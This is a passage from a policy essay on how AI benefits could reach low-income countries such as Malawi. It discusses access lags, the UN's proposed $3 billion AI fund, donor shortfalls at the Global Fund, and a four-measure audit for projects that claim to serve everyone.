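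If they are right, the argument for a fast transition needs adjusting, because an earlier launch may only lengthen the access lag. Suppose that a clinic won't have power, staff and a working supply of medicine until 2036, and that a new treatment takes a year to produce after launch. Patients can get the treatment only once it has been produced and the clinic is ready, so they get it in 2036 whether it launches in 2030 or 2032. Getting the clinic ready by 2034 would bring them the treatment two years sooner under either launch date.

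Shortening the access lag would then be even more valuable compared with launching earlier. For patients in a well-equipped hospital, launching two years earlier would still bring the treatment two years sooner. If AI itself speeds up building the clinic, an earlier launch would also help the patients in Malawi, though probably by less than two years.

A developer who wants benefits soon should therefore find out what will delay them in each place and start fixing it before launch. AstraZeneca and Gilead did this when they licensed other manufacturers early. An AI developer could test its system with Malawian nurses, agree with regulators on what evidence they will want, and settle prices with health ministries. Most of this work needs people who know clinics and procurement, so it needn't take many researchers away from the system. But the developer can't provide electricity for a whole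 country, so someone else has to pay for that.

### The UN's proposed fund

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI "to put a floor under the AI divide". The United Nations report on financing, which Guterres submitted in July 2025, says the least prepared countries need some computing power, data, skills and the ability to reuse models that others have trained. According to the report, private investors will probably stay away from these countries because the returns are too low for the risk. The money would have to come from philanthropy, aid or the countries' own taxes.

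Guterres asked for $3 billion for the fund in February 2026, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). That is about $1.50 for each person who is offline, and roughly what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in two months in early 2026. In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund. It was still a proposal at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, and the UN's accounts of the two meetings mention no pledges or payments.

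Plans to share computing power have got no further. People at the Barbados summit proposed that governments, companies and charities set up regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic supply, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's closing statement urged everyone to invest more but didn't commit anyone to an amount. The UN's most concrete step is a planned network of training and research centres. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated institutions for it by July.

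AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the White House's science adviser warned the Security Council that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A fund for training and computers needn't govern anything, but raising money for it will be harder if the United States, which has the richest AI companies, is suspicious of it.

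The Global Fund, which finances health programs, has struggled to raise money despite having saved 70 million lives by its own estimate. It needed $18 billion for 2026 to 2028, but nine of its ten largest donors cut their pledges, according to Human Rights Watch's *Donor nation cuts to global health financing affect millions* (2026). Pledges totaled $12.64 billion, according to The Global Fund's *Eighth Replenishment*. Donors can also be slow to pay what they pledge. The United States had paid $3.12 billion of the $6 billion it promised for 2023 to 2025 when Think Global Health's *The United States Maintains Its Global Fund Commitment* appeared. A project that plans to leave distribution to a UN fund should assume that the money will come late and fall short.

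### An audit for a project that claims to serve everyone

A funder can test such a claim with four measures. The project should publish its targets before launch, and someone it doesn't pay or appoint should check the results.

| Measure | What to publish | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Access lag by income group | Months from launch until 10 per cent and 50 per cent of the people who need the benefit have it, in low-, middle- and high-income countries | The project reports only its first pilot, or the poorest group's lag grows with each new release |
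| Share of value reaching the poorest half | Gains in health, learning and income for the poorest half of the world, as a share of all gains | The poorest half gets less than 8 per cent of the added income |
| Languages served | Scores for accuracy and safety in each language, from tests that its speakers designed | The list of supported languages gets longer while scores stay poor or unpublished |
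| Enforceable commitments | Each promise, who can enforce it and in which court | The project can cancel its main promises by itself |

The project has to measure the access lag at a level of use that matters. By first use, Guinea was three weeks behind Britain. For an AI tutor, the measure should be regular use. If trying it once is enough, the Tennessee programme reached 96 per cent of its students. The project should also count everyone who needs the benefit, not just registered users, because people who are offline never appear in its usage figures.

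The 8 per cent threshold is roughly the poorest half's present share of world income, according to the World Inequality Lab. If the poorest half gets a smaller share of the gains from the new technology, the technology is making the world more unequal. Equal shares would give them 50 per cent, so the gains could pass this test and still be very unequal. Auditors should report health and learning separately from income, since a treatment that saves a poor child's life adds very little to anyone's revenue. They should also check how benefits are distributed within the poorest half, because the trial in Sierra Leone shows that the average can be good while the people who started furthest behind are left out.

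The share of intended users whose own language passes the test is a better measure of language coverage than the number of languages that pass. A developer could add fifty small European languages and still fail most people in rural Malawi. Where mistakes are dangerous, such as in working out a child's dose, the pass mark should be the same as for English.

The last measure is the easiest to check, because an auditor only has to read the contracts. A promise counts if a beneficiary, an independent trustee or a government can take the project to court for breaking it. Revocable pledges and gifts at the board's discretion don't count, however large they are, and neither does a promise to pay cross-border taxes that no government has yet imposed.

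Governments that buy AI can write some of these commitments into their purchase contracts. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that a buyer's ability to cut off a model in an emergency should be "a condition of the sale", and that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a local bank, allAfrica reports. A health ministry could also insist on a fixed price, a minimum score in Chichewa and notice before the developer withdraws a model. Malawi alone has little bargaining power over a company in California, but thirty countries buying together would have more, and they could refuse to sign until the developer agreed to publish its access lag.
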